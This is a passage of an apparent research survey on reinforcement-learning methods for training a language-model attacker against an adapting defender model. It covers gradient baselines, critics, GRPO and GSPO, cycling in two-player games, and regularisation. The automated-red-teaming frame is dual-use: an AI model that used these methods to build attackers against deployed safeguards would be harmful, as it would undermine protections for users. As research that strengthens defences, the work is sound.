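The rare failure has a gradient nine times as long as the common success. Without a baseline, the failure's reward of zero cancels its gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 restores that gradient to nearly full size and increases the variance 64-fold. An attacker that usually beats a weak defender is in a similar position.

The zero in the last row depends on there being only two attacks, because evidence against one is evidence for the other. With a hundred equally likely attacks and only one that works, a failure gives almost no information about which of the other 99 would have worked, and no constant baseline can supply it.

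Learning the best baseline is also hard. Keane and Gao trained a network to predict it and added it to PPO on two simulated control tasks, running each version 50 times. The variance stayed about the same on both tasks. Learning speed did not change noticeably on a walking robot, and ordinary PPO learned slightly faster on a lunar lander. When they froze the policies and used plain REINFORCE, the learned baseline gave more variance than an ordinary one, probably because the network's predictions were not accurate enough. In a three-armed bandit that they could solve exactly, using a separate baseline for each parameter cut the variance roughly tenfold further, but training converged no faster.

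A baseline may also help in ways other than reducing variance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses the natural policy gradient, a variant that, for a softmax over actions, divides each sampled reward by the probability of the action that earned it. The variance of this update is unbounded with or without a baseline. Without one, the algorithm has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior action, but subtracting the current average reward makes it converge to the best one. The paper attributes the difference to less aggressive steps. Measured variance therefore doesn't fully show whether a baseline is helping.

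### Critics, and the bias they bring

Unlike a constant baseline, a critic can remove the noise that comes from some objectives being easier than others. A critic used only as a baseline adds no bias, however inaccurate its predictions are, as long as they don't depend on the token being evaluated. Inaccurate predictions remove less noise, or add some.

Pan and colleagues measured the gain on language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that were learning mathematics. They had already trained their 8-billion-parameter critic on about 8.2 million sampled solutions. Used as a baseline, the critic cut the variance of the first gradient step by about 30%, the same reduction as taking roughly 40% more samples.

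*Bootstrapping* relies more on the critic. It uses the change in the critic's prediction from before a token to after it as that token's advantage, instead of waiting for the whole output's score. Keane and Gao found that this reduced variance far more than any baseline did. However, the critic's errors now bias the average gradient, and more samples can't remove that bias. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on the critic's estimates alone, it improved faster at first than with their unbiased estimator, then slowed while the unbiased version kept improving.

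A co-trained defender should make this worse, because with an out-of-date critic the attacker would train partly against the old defender.

### Baselines that depend on the attack

Could the baseline depend on the attack itself? Subtracting a prediction $\phi(y)$ changes the average gradient, so the estimator has to add a correction:

$$\hat g=\big(r-\phi(y)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(y)\big].$$

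If $\phi$ predicts the reward well, little noise remains in the first term, and the second often takes little compute because it doesn't involve the defender. Statisticians call the subtracted quantity a *control variate*. It has a known average and cancels part of the noise. Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported large gains from baselines of this kind.

To find out why, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance into parts due to the situation, the choice of action, and everything that happens after the action. Letting the baseline depend on the action reduces only the second part. On a simulated humanoid, with the total reward as the learning signal, events after the action contributed so much variance that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would barely have helped. With a bootstrapped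 signal, a perfect one would have helped, but the ones they could learn did no better than an ordinary baseline.

The published gains from action-dependent baselines came largely from details of the code. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled the first term of the estimator to unit variance but not the correction, which biased the gradient. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled both, Q-Prop performed about the same as TRPO, the older algorithm it was meant to improve on. Another paper had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but its comparison used a poorly fitted critic, and an ordinary baseline brought a similar reduction. Its code also introduced bias by fitting the baseline to the same batch it then corrected. The biased version did best on the humanoid but was unstable on another robot. Tucker and colleagues also found two serious errors in the code for a third method,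 and its advantage disappeared once they fixed them. Giving the critic information about the time left in the episode helped more than any action-dependent baseline, and did not bias the gradient.

Tucker and colleagues allowed for cases in which one action decides the outcome, and an attack prompt with a single decisive sentence could be one. Text also has the advantage that appending a token changes it in a fully predictable way, so within a single prompt the later randomness comes from the model's own later tokens. Pan and colleagues use this by subtracting the predicted advantages of all the tokens in an output, with a correction that keeps the gradient unbiased. This lowered the variance below that of the plain critic baseline for two of their three models. In the third, which has 1.7 billion parameters, a few extreme prediction errors seem to have cancelled the gain.

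Pan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on the MATH500 test after 100 updates on 0.8 million sampled solutions. A variant of GRPO scored 80.3% after about 6,000 updates on 1.6 million solutions, and plain REINFORCE scored 75.5%. The comparison leaves out the 8.2 million solutions used to train the critic. The problems also had fixed answers, and Pan and colleagues have not tested the method in random environments, such as the one an attacker faces when the defender samples its replies.

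### Comparing attacks within a group

The average reward of several attacks sampled for the same objective can serve as a baseline, so no critic is needed. Including the reward of the output being scored in that average introduces a harmless bias, which multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the group size, and leaves its direction unchanged. With groups of 16, the gradient shrinks by about 6%. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues used, avoids the bias by averaging only the rewards of the other outputs.

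GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a bigger change. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what the algorithm maximises as a result. If the attacker succeeds on an objective with probability $p$, ordinary policy gradients follow $\nabla p$. GRPO, with large groups, follows

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p.$$

The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. So GRPO gives large weights to objectives the attacker rarely achieves, which is probably welcome, but equally large weights to those it has almost mastered.

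The paper proposes dividing by the group's average reward instead. The weight then approaches $1/p$ as groups grow, and objectives that are already easy get no extra emphasis. In an experiment on mazes, models trained this way with 4 attempts per maze beat models trained by RLOO with 128. For plain REINFORCE, extra samples only make the gradient estimate more accurate, and if the objective gives little weight to hard cases, an accurate gradient will too.

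None of these formulas helps if every attempt in a group fails. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for mathematical reasoning, discards groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so replacing them makes the average update larger and less noisy without changing its direction. Unmodified GRPO scored 30 on a mathematics competition. The score rose to 36 when the developers made another change that concerned noise and stopped penalising solutions merely for exceeding the length limit. They added resampling last, after four other changes, and the score rose from 42 to 50. Because the changes were cumulative, the results don't show what resampling would do alone.

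*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that resampling requires extra computation. The DAPO paper argues that the longest outputs usually dominate generation time, and reports that its own run reached the same score sooner with resampling. That argument is weaker for an attacker that pays for each query to a commercial defender. At a success rate of 1% and groups of 16, it takes on average 6.7 groups, or 108 attacks, to find one group with mixed results. Resampling also keeps groups whose only successes are the judge's mistakes. If the attacker never succeeds on an objective, the sampling could go on forever.

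### One ratio for a whole prompt

Reusing a batch for several updates brings in the probability ratios, whose product over a long prompt varies wildly. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces PPO's separate ratio for each token with one number for the whole output. *HISPO* (2026) gives the definition, a geometric mean over the $T$ tokens:

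$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

GSPO clips this number, so it either keeps or clips each output as a whole. The method is now also used to train agents for long tasks. *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it to train a search agent, and *ACLArena* (2026) adopted it for every stage of training because single-token ratios had high variance over long sequences.

Taking the root steadies the ratio by removing most of the correction. In the earlier example of a 300-token prompt, the geometric mean $s$ is nearly always between 0.98 and 1.01. An output with $s=0.995$ should have a weight of 0.22, and one with $s=1.005$ should have a weight of 4.5. GSPO reduces this twentyfold difference to 1%.

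If the weights are all close to 1, they barely change the update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing them from a GSPO-style method while keeping the clipping. On mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter model, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it agrees with the arithmetic. GSPO's benefit probably comes from the clipping, which stops further learning from outputs whose probability has moved too far. This limits the step but does not correct the mismatch between the old samples and the new policy.

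*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) lists two drawbacks: using one number for all tokens hides which tokens mattered, and the tight clipping limits that GSPO often needs can slow learning.

### A separate baseline for each player

When one network plays both sides of a game, a single average reward is useless as a baseline. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, with rewards of $+1$ and $-1$. The first player's average reward is $+0.2$ and the second player's is $-0.2$, so the average over both roles is zero. Subtracting zero changes nothing, so each of the first player's moves still gets an extra $+0.2$ on average, which reflects only the advantage of its role.

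In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. They kept a running average of the reward for each combination of game and role. With their settings, each average mostly reflects the last twenty or so games, far fewer than the 128 in a batch, so it can adjust as an opponent keeps improving.

Without these baselines, training broke down between 100 and 200 steps. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Its accuracy on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, while accuracy with separate baselines rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues compared their method with plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, and not with a version that shares one baseline between the roles. In a zero-sum game,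 those two alternatives differ little because a shared baseline stays near zero.

The gradients in the failed run spiked erratically and then shrank almost to zero. Anyone watching only the size of the updates could have mistaken the last phase for convergence. The experiment is good evidence that variance can make self-play training fail and that a baseline that takes little compute can prevent this, at least in small games where both players share a network. It doesn't test whether training converges when the attacker and defender are separate, and Liu and colleagues judged success mainly by reasoning tests and win rates, not by exploitability.

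### Text generators and their discriminators

Text generation has the longest record of using policy gradients against a learning opponent. A discriminator that judges only finished text gives one reward for a whole sentence. In SeqGAN, Yu and colleagues got a reward for each token by having the generator complete every partial sentence several times and averaging the discriminator's scores for the completions. They used these averages as the rewards in REINFORCE. Before adversarial training, they trained the generator by maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of raising the probability of each next token in real text. On synthetic data, whose true distribution they knew, the adversarial stage improved on likelihood training alone.

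Many variants followed, usually with the same kind of pretraining, which made it hard to tell how much the adversarial stage contributed. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia and colleagues compared such generators with likelihood-trained models while varying the sampling temperature, which trades quality against diversity. The likelihood-trained models did better across the whole range. Some of the reported improvements in quality had come with a loss of diversity that the usual tests didn't measure.

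De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues dropped the pretraining in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019). Their system, ScratchGAN, used large batches to average out noise and a discriminator that scored each token as it was generated, which gave the generator dense rewards without extra completions. They also regularised the discriminator to keep it from overfitting its training examples and giving the generator useless scores. ScratchGAN performed comparably to likelihood training on news text and Wikipedia articles, by measures of both quality and diversity.

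Training can therefore succeed despite noisy gradients, even from a random start. But the regularisation acts on the opponent rather than the estimator, so the result doesn't show that variance reduction alone is enough. Even with these techniques, the generator only matched one trained by likelihood, a simpler method that computes its gradient from real text and needs no samples from the generator. An attacker usually can't use likelihood training, because nobody has a large collection of attacks that work on a new defender. If one existed, likelihood training on it would be an obvious first step.

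Dense rewards are useful for training attackers too, because partial credit makes it less common for all the rewards in a group to be identical. But they also change what the attacker learns. If the judge gives partial credit for vague replies that sound compliant, the attacker learns to elicit those replies.

### Going round the estimator

A *differentiable relaxation* avoids the score-function estimator by letting the attacker output blends of tokens, which are continuous, so gradients can flow back through them. The best-known version, which two groups published in 2016 as the Gumbel-softmax and the Concrete distribution, adds random noise to the token scores and applies a softmax with a temperature. A high temperature gives steady gradients, but they are computed on blends that the attacker can never send. Lowering the temperature brings the blends closer to real tokens and reduces the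 bias, but makes the gradients noisy again.

The gradient of a relaxed reward can point in the wrong direction. For example, if two possible tokens are coded as 0 and 1 and the reward is $(x-0.4)^2$, the first token earns 0.16 and the second earns 0.36. Raising the second token's probability $p$ therefore always increases the expected reward, at a rate of 0.20. A crude relaxation that feeds in the average token, $x=p$, has derivative $2(p-0.4)$. At $p=0.2$ this is $-0.4$, so the attacker moves towards the worse token. The relaxed reward is accurate at $x=0$ and $x=1$ but misleading in between, where $x$ doesn't represent any real text.

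Some later estimators remove this bias by using a relaxation only as a control variate. It is still impossible to differentiate directly through a black-box defender.

### If the gradient were exact

Suppose a method gave the exact gradient. In matching pennies, let the attacker use its first attack 80% of the time while the defender guards against each attack half the time. The attacker's exact gradient is zero, so its strategy doesn't change at first. The defender's gradient pushes it to guard more against the first attack, and once it does, the attacker's gradient shifts towards the second. This happens without any sampling, so the second premise still holds.

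Reducing the noise doesn't prevent mode collapse either, because the toy attacker's exact gradient favours the attack worth 1.0 over the one worth 0.9 from the first step.

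## Why two learners can circle instead of settling

A version of matching pennies simple enough to work by hand shows why two learners with exact gradients circle the equilibrium and what can stop the circling.

### A game with no noise

Let $x=2p-1$ measure how strongly the attacker favours its first attack, from $-1$ (never uses it) to $1$ (always uses it). Let $y=1-2q$ measure how strongly the defender favours guarding against the second attack. The attacker's expected reward, $-(2p-1)(2q-1)$, becomes

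$$f(x,y)=xy.$$

The attacker ascends in $x$, the defender descends in $y$, and the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. We can ignore the limits at $\pm1$ for now. The attacker's gradient is $y$ and the defender's is $x$, so if both move at the same time with step size $\eta$,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms:

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

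With $\eta=0.1$, every step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps and about 145 in 1,000. It grows because each step is tangent to a circle centered on the equilibrium, and a step along a tangent always ends outside the circle.

Smaller steps follow the circle more closely but never lead inwards. At $\eta=0.1$ a full loop takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. At $\eta=0.01$ a loop takes about 630 steps and increases it by 3%.

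Developers often train the two players in turn, so that the defender responds to the attacker's new policy and the last equation becomes $y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_{t+1}$. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved that players who take turns in games of this kind stay within bounds but keep cycling. In the $xy$ game, taking turns keeps the quantity

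$$x^2+y^2+\eta xy$$

exactly constant for any $\eta$, and for step sizes below 2 this confines the players to an ellipse. If they start at $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, their distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever.

To make the players converge, we can add a pull towards zero with strength $\tau$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(y_t-\tau x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta(x_t+\tau y_t).$$

Simultaneous steps now multiply the squared distance by $(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2$, which is 0.9901 when $\eta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1. The distance falls to 61% of its starting value after 100 steps and to less than 1% after 1,000. If the pull is too weak for the step size, the players still spiral outwards, which happens at $\eta=0.1$ when $\tau$ is below about 0.05.

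This pull does no harm because the equilibrium is at zero. If we moved the equilibrium to $(0.5,0)$ and kept pulling towards zero, the players would settle at about $(0.495,0.050)$. Such a pull is called regularisation, and it usually makes training settle slightly off the equilibrium.

### The last policy and the average policy

The *last iterate* is the policy at the end of training, and the *average iterate* is the average of all the policies during training. When the players take turns without a pull, the last iterate never gets closer to equilibrium, but the average does. Each update adds $\eta y$ to $x$, so the sum of all the $y$ values equals the total change in $x$ divided by $\eta$. Since $x$ stays bounded, so does the sum, and the average of $y$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ steps. The same argument works for $x$.

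Averaging fails if the players spiral outwards without limit. After 1,000 simultaneous steps from a distance of 1, the average is at a distance of 1.44.

Many classical convergence theorems for zero-sum games concern only the average of the policies played during training. That is enough if a policy is a short list of probabilities, because the expected reward is linear in each player's probabilities. It is much less useful for a neural network, because averaging the weights does not average the behaviour they produce, even for a single softmax. Suppose an attacker uses its first attack 99.9% of the time in one half of training and 50% of the time in the other. The average of the probabilities is about 75%, but averaging the underlying scores gives a policy that uses the attack 97% of the time. Cen and Chi call the averaging of neural networks intractable. Developers could instead reproduce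 the average policy by drawing a saved version of the attacker at random for each attempt, but they would have to store and run many copies of a large model.

Someone who trains an attacker and uses the final checkpoint gets the last iterate, so theorems about averages say little about that attacker.

### Drift towards certainty

Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so real policies cannot spiral outwards forever. The *multiplicative weights* algorithm keeps probabilities within these limits. It multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the action's expected reward against the current opponent, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Cen and Chi note that the natural policy gradient for a softmax policy gives the same update. Near the middle of matching pennies, this update behaves like simultaneous steps on $xy$, and the squared distance from the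 middle again grows by 1% each step at $\eta=0.1$.

Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) that this outward movement is general. When a game has an equilibrium that uses every action, players who follow multiplicative weights move away from it and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. This holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes, or if one of them uses a related method such as gradient descent. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes the movement near the boundary as erratic.

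In matching pennies, a player near the boundary of the strategy space plays one action almost every time. An attacker in this state may look as if it has collapsed onto a single attack at one checkpoint, but a later checkpoint may favour the other attack. When an attacker narrows against a frozen defender, the defender doesn't adapt, so there is no similar pressure to switch.

The ordinary softmax policy gradient also adapts slowly near the boundary. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) traces this to the factor $\pi_k$ in the expected gradient for an action's score, $\pi_k(R_k-\bar R)$. This factor makes rare attacks hard to learn, and it also slows the return to an action that the policy has almost abandoned. The dominant action's score barely falls either, because its expected reward is almost exactly the average.

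Suppose the attacker has come to rely on its first attack, and the defender switches to guarding against it all the time. The first attack now earns $-1$ and the second earns $+1$. With $\eta=0.1$, the attacker needs roughly this many exact updates to get back to using each attack half the time:

| Initial share of first attack | Softmax policy gradient | Same update without the factor $\pi_k$ |
|---|---|---|
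| 90% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 270 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 2,500 | 35 |

Hennes and colleagues give a similar example in which an opponent shows one side of the coin for the first 40% of the rounds and the other side for the rest. They measured *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and that of the best fixed action. Multiplicative weights had nearly constant regret. The regret of the softmax policy gradient grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when they tuned the step size for each number of rounds. When they added a third action that always loses, the policy gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Just after the opponent switches, the learner is losing almost every round, so the third action is hardly worse than average and its score barely falls.

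The proposed remedy, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), leaves out the factor $\pi_k$. It was tested with neural networks on two small poker games and a card-bidding game, with the sign of the rewards reversed twice during training. In all three games, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster than the softmax policy gradient and ended closer to it. In a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, even the average policy of the softmax method failed to reach equilibrium, so the classical guarantee for averages does not automatically extend to ordinary policy gradients.

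NeuRD lets a policy switch its preferred action quickly but does not stop the cycling. In a game with a single decision and exact rewards, it is identical to multiplicative weights, which drift to the boundary. In their neural network tests, Hennes and colleagues added a separate entropy term, which rewards randomness, to make the last iterate converge. NeuRD is also noisier than the ordinary update. When only one action is sampled, an unbiased estimate has to divide by that action's probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the factor $\pi_k$ cancels this division in the ordinary update, but NeuRD omits that factor. In NeuRD, an action with a probability of 1% therefore gets a weight of 100 when the attacker samples it.

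### What the theorems say about policy gradients

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known negative result. In these games, the players jointly control a system with linear dynamics, and each tries to minimize its own quadratic cost. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that the equilibrium can be a saddle point of the gradient dynamics, which attracts the players from some directions and repels them in others. Policy gradient then fails to converge from almost every starting point, however close to the equilibrium the players start and however small their steps.

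To find out how common this is, they sampled 1,000 small two-player games at each of many parameter settings. The share with such an equilibrium ranged from 0% to about 25% across settings. In two of these games, they started the players close to the equilibrium and ran policy gradient with exact gradients. The players moved away into a stable cycle, and the average of their policies did not match the equilibrium either.

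This result concerns only general-sum games, in which the players' costs need not add up to zero, although the paper's title is broader. Mazumdar and colleagues note that in the zero-sum version, policy gradient always converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, and other researchers have proved that a projected variant converges globally. Near the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the players' effects on each other only rotate them, while the curvature of each player's own objective draws them inwards. Convergence here is therefore consistent with the $xy$ example, which lacks the curvature that quadratic costs provide.

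Bullwinkel and colleagues add rewards for coherence and helpfulness, so their setup is not exactly zero-sum either, and the zero-sum guarantee would not cover it even if their models were linear. The negative result shows only that such training could cycle indefinitely.

On the positive side, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two players using REINFORCE can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with many steps, even if neither sees the other's actions. The theorem needs several assumptions:

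- The game has finitely many states and actions, both players see the current state, and every step has some chance of ending the game.
- Each player stores a separate probability for every action in every state. It also picks a random action a small share of the time, which keeps the variance of the REINFORCE estimate finite.
- The starting states cover the states that best responses would visit reasonably well.
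- One player learns much more slowly than the other.

Under these conditions, the slow player's exploitability, averaged over all its policies during training, falls below any chosen target $\epsilon$ within a number of episodes polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game. A policy drawn at random from the slow player's history therefore has low expected exploitability. The theorem does not guarantee that the slow player's last policy is good, or that any of the fast player's policies are.

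The theorem sets the slow player's learning rate in proportion to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's in proportion to $\epsilon^{6}$, so for $\epsilon=0.1$ the fast player's rate is about 30,000 times the slow player's, ignoring constants. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents, and a much smaller ratio may be enough.

Matching pennies shows why the guarantee covers only one player. With the limits at $\pm1$ restored and equal learning rates, both players end up swinging across almost the whole range. If the defender's steps are instead 100 times smaller than the attacker's, the attacker still swings from one pure attack to the other, but it switches before the defender has moved far. After an initial phase, $y$ stays within about $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ of equilibrium, so the defender guards against each attack between 45% and 55% of the time.

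This suits a developer who mainly wants a robust defender, and it resembles the common practice of updating the attacker many times for each defender update. It is less useful for someone who wants a good attacker, because the fast-learning attacker ends up close to a best response to the current defender, which can be a single attack.

Cen and Chi describe later work that combined different learning speeds with entropy regularisation and a softmax policy, and proved that the last iterate converges. For games where players have private information, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that at least one policy reached during training comes close to the equilibrium of a regularised game. To use this result, a developer would still have to find out which checkpoint contains that policy.

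### Looking one step ahead

Another way to stop the circling is to anticipate the opponent's next move. In the *extragradient* method, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In the $xy$ game the trial point is $(x+\eta y,\ y-\eta x)$, and the actual update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=(1-\eta^2)y_t-\eta x_t.$$

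With $\eta=0.1$, these steps are the same as those with a pull of strength 0.1, so each step again multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901. The lookahead pulls the learners towards the equilibrium, wherever it is, so it avoids the bias of pulling towards a point chosen in advance.

Extragradient needs two gradients per update, while *optimistic* methods need one because they reuse the previous gradient, stepping along twice the current gradient minus the last one. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in its last iterate. Cen and Chi add that the proof assumes a unique equilibrium. Later work showed that the error shrinks geometrically, but at a rate that depends on unspecified properties of the game. Zhang, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference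 Feedback*, extended the geometric rate to learning from human preferences, treated as a zero-sum game. They wanted to avoid regularisation because it introduces bias.

The theory is less complete for games with many steps. Daskalakis and colleagues ran extragradient with exact gradients on small stochastic games, some of them randomly generated, and it appeared to converge. They left a proof of convergence as an open problem, even for games with one state.

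All of this assumes exact gradients. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) showed that sampling noise can make extragradient diverge where it would otherwise converge. In the paper's example, many copies of the $xy$ game are played at once, and each gradient is estimated from a random batch of the copies. The trial step and the actual step use different batches.

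If a copy is in both batches, it gets a proper extragradient step and moves inwards. If it is only in the batch for the actual step, its trial step never happened, so it gets a plain simultaneous step and moves outwards. When each batch contains a share $b$ of the copies, the expected squared distance changes at every step by a factor of

$$1+b\,\eta^2\,(1-2b+b\,\eta^2).$$

This exceeds 1 whenever the batch contains at most half of the copies. With $\eta=0.1$ and a tenth of the copies in each batch, the typical distance grows about 55-fold in 10,000 steps, while the same method with full batches converges quickly.

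The example is extreme because its noise grows with the distance from equilibrium and nothing limits the parameters. Chavdarova and colleagues note that if the players were confined to a bounded region, the average iterate would still converge. Attack probabilities and rewards have limits, so the players are more likely to hover around the equilibrium without reaching it. In the regularised $xy$ game with $\eta=\tau=0.1$, independent noise with total variance $v$ in the two gradients keeps the mean squared distance from equilibrium at about $v$. If one sample gives $v=1$, the players wander over most of the available range. Averaging 100 samples per update would reduce the typical distance to 0.1.

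Noise and cycling are partly linked in practice, because too much noise can make the methods that stop cycling fail. To reduce the noise, Chavdarova and colleagues occasionally compute the gradient on the whole training set and use it to correct the estimates from small batches. An attacker's developers cannot do exactly the same, because the attacker's gradient is an average over every output it could produce, and no finite dataset contains them all.

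### Pulling towards a reference that moves

Most practical methods for large games use regularisation. *Magnetic mirror descent*, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses each new policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t),$$

where $y$ is once again the attacker's output and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current policy $\pi_t$, which limits the size of the step. The middle term pulls it towards a reference policy $\rho$, the "magnet". Solving for the best policy gives

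$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \big[\pi_t(y)\,\rho(y)^{\eta\alpha}\,e^{\eta R(y)}\big]^{1/(1+\eta\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha=0$, this is multiplicative weights, which drifts to the boundary. Limiting the step size is therefore not enough to stop the players from circling; they also need the pull towards $\rho$. For the same reason, a language model's KL penalty should dampen the cycling if it penalizes divergence from a frozen reference model, which plays the role of $\rho$, but not if it only penalizes divergence from the previous policy.

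With a fixed magnet, the players converge to the equilibrium of the regularised game, which usually differs from that of the original game. Weaker regularisation reduces this bias but slows training. According to Cen and Chi, regularisation alone takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium of the original game, because the learning rate has to shrink along with the regularisation strength. Adding optimistic updates reduces this to about $1/\epsilon$ steps.

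Another way to remove the bias is to move the reference. Perolat and colleagues did this with R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics) to train a network to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The players train under a pull towards a reference until they settle. Their policies then become the new reference, and the process repeats.

The $xy$ game with its equilibrium moved to $(0.5,0)$ shows why this works. If the reference starts at zero, 0.5 away from the equilibrium, and $\tau=0.1$, the players settle about 0.050 from the equilibrium. If that point becomes the new reference, they settle about 0.005 away, and each further round brings them roughly ten times closer. Magnetic mirror descent can move its magnet in the same way.

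For a language-model attacker, a frozen reference favours prompts that the original model would have written, which may exclude some effective attacks. A moving reference loosens that restriction, but it gives less protection against unreadable output because the attacker can drift any distance from the original model over time.

### Tuned policy gradients in larger games

Researchers often treated ordinary policy gradients as weak baselines for zero-sum games with hidden information because of the theory about cycling. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that poor tuning explained much of these methods' bad reputation. They compared seven algorithms on five games: liar's dice, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between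 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, far more than the small poker games usually used to measure exploitability. They wrote software that computes exploitability exactly in these games, so they did not have to rely on win rates between algorithms.

Three of the algorithms were general policy gradient methods: PPO, a variant of it called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. R-NaD was the fourth. The other three came from game theory:

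- NFSP builds on fictitious play, in which each player learns a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies.
- PSRO repeatedly solves a small game between the policies it has already trained, and then adds a best response to the solution.
- ESCHER adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for solving poker, which reduces regret separately in each situation.

For every combination of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with 3 random seeds each, then reran the best 5 settings with 10 new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps. The general policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. R-NaD and NFSP matched or nearly matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. PSRO did badly in most games, and ESCHER did badly in all of them. Direct matches between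 the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

This is strong evidence that policy gradients don't have to cycle into highly exploitable strategies, although they did not fully converge. On the study's scale, 0 means equilibrium and 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins. Rudolph and colleagues' version of magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 on hidden-move noughts and crosses and 0.20 on the harder version of Hex. PSRO's median scores in the tuning runs were 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. A conventional solver that stores a separate strategy for every situation, which would be impossible for text, reached 0.0004 and 0.001.

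Entropy regularisation gives the policy a bonus for being random, which pulls it towards the uniform distribution, much like a magnet with uniform $\rho$. Changing the size of this bonus alone altered exploitability drastically. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Someone who ran PPO with default settings could easily have concluded that policy gradients do not work in these games.

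Every policy gradient run in the study used some entropy regularisation. Tuning started from a coefficient of 0.05 and varied it by up to a factor of eight in either direction, so the lowest value was about 0.006. The experiments therefore support regularised policy gradients, as the theory does, but do not test unregularised ones. The policy gradient runs also reduced their learning rates over time, which may have helped the last iterate to settle.

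Rudolph and colleagues warn against generalising too far. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one version of each game-theoretic method, although dozens exist. Some of those methods might need very different settings or longer training, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. In one of the Hex games, the first player can also always win without randomising, so the game is a weak test of whether that player can learn to randomise its actions.

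In a board game, the entropy bonus acts directly on the choice between moves. For a language model, however, developers usually apply it to individual tokens, so an attacker can earn it by rewording the same attack. The bonus may therefore do little to stop the attacker from cycling between types of attack as the defender adapts to each one.

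## Why maximising reward narrows the attacker

The third premise is that maximising expected reward favours one attack over many. This happens because the highest-scoring policy can itself be narrow, and because training can end at a narrow policy even when a broader one would score just as well.

### What counts as mode collapse

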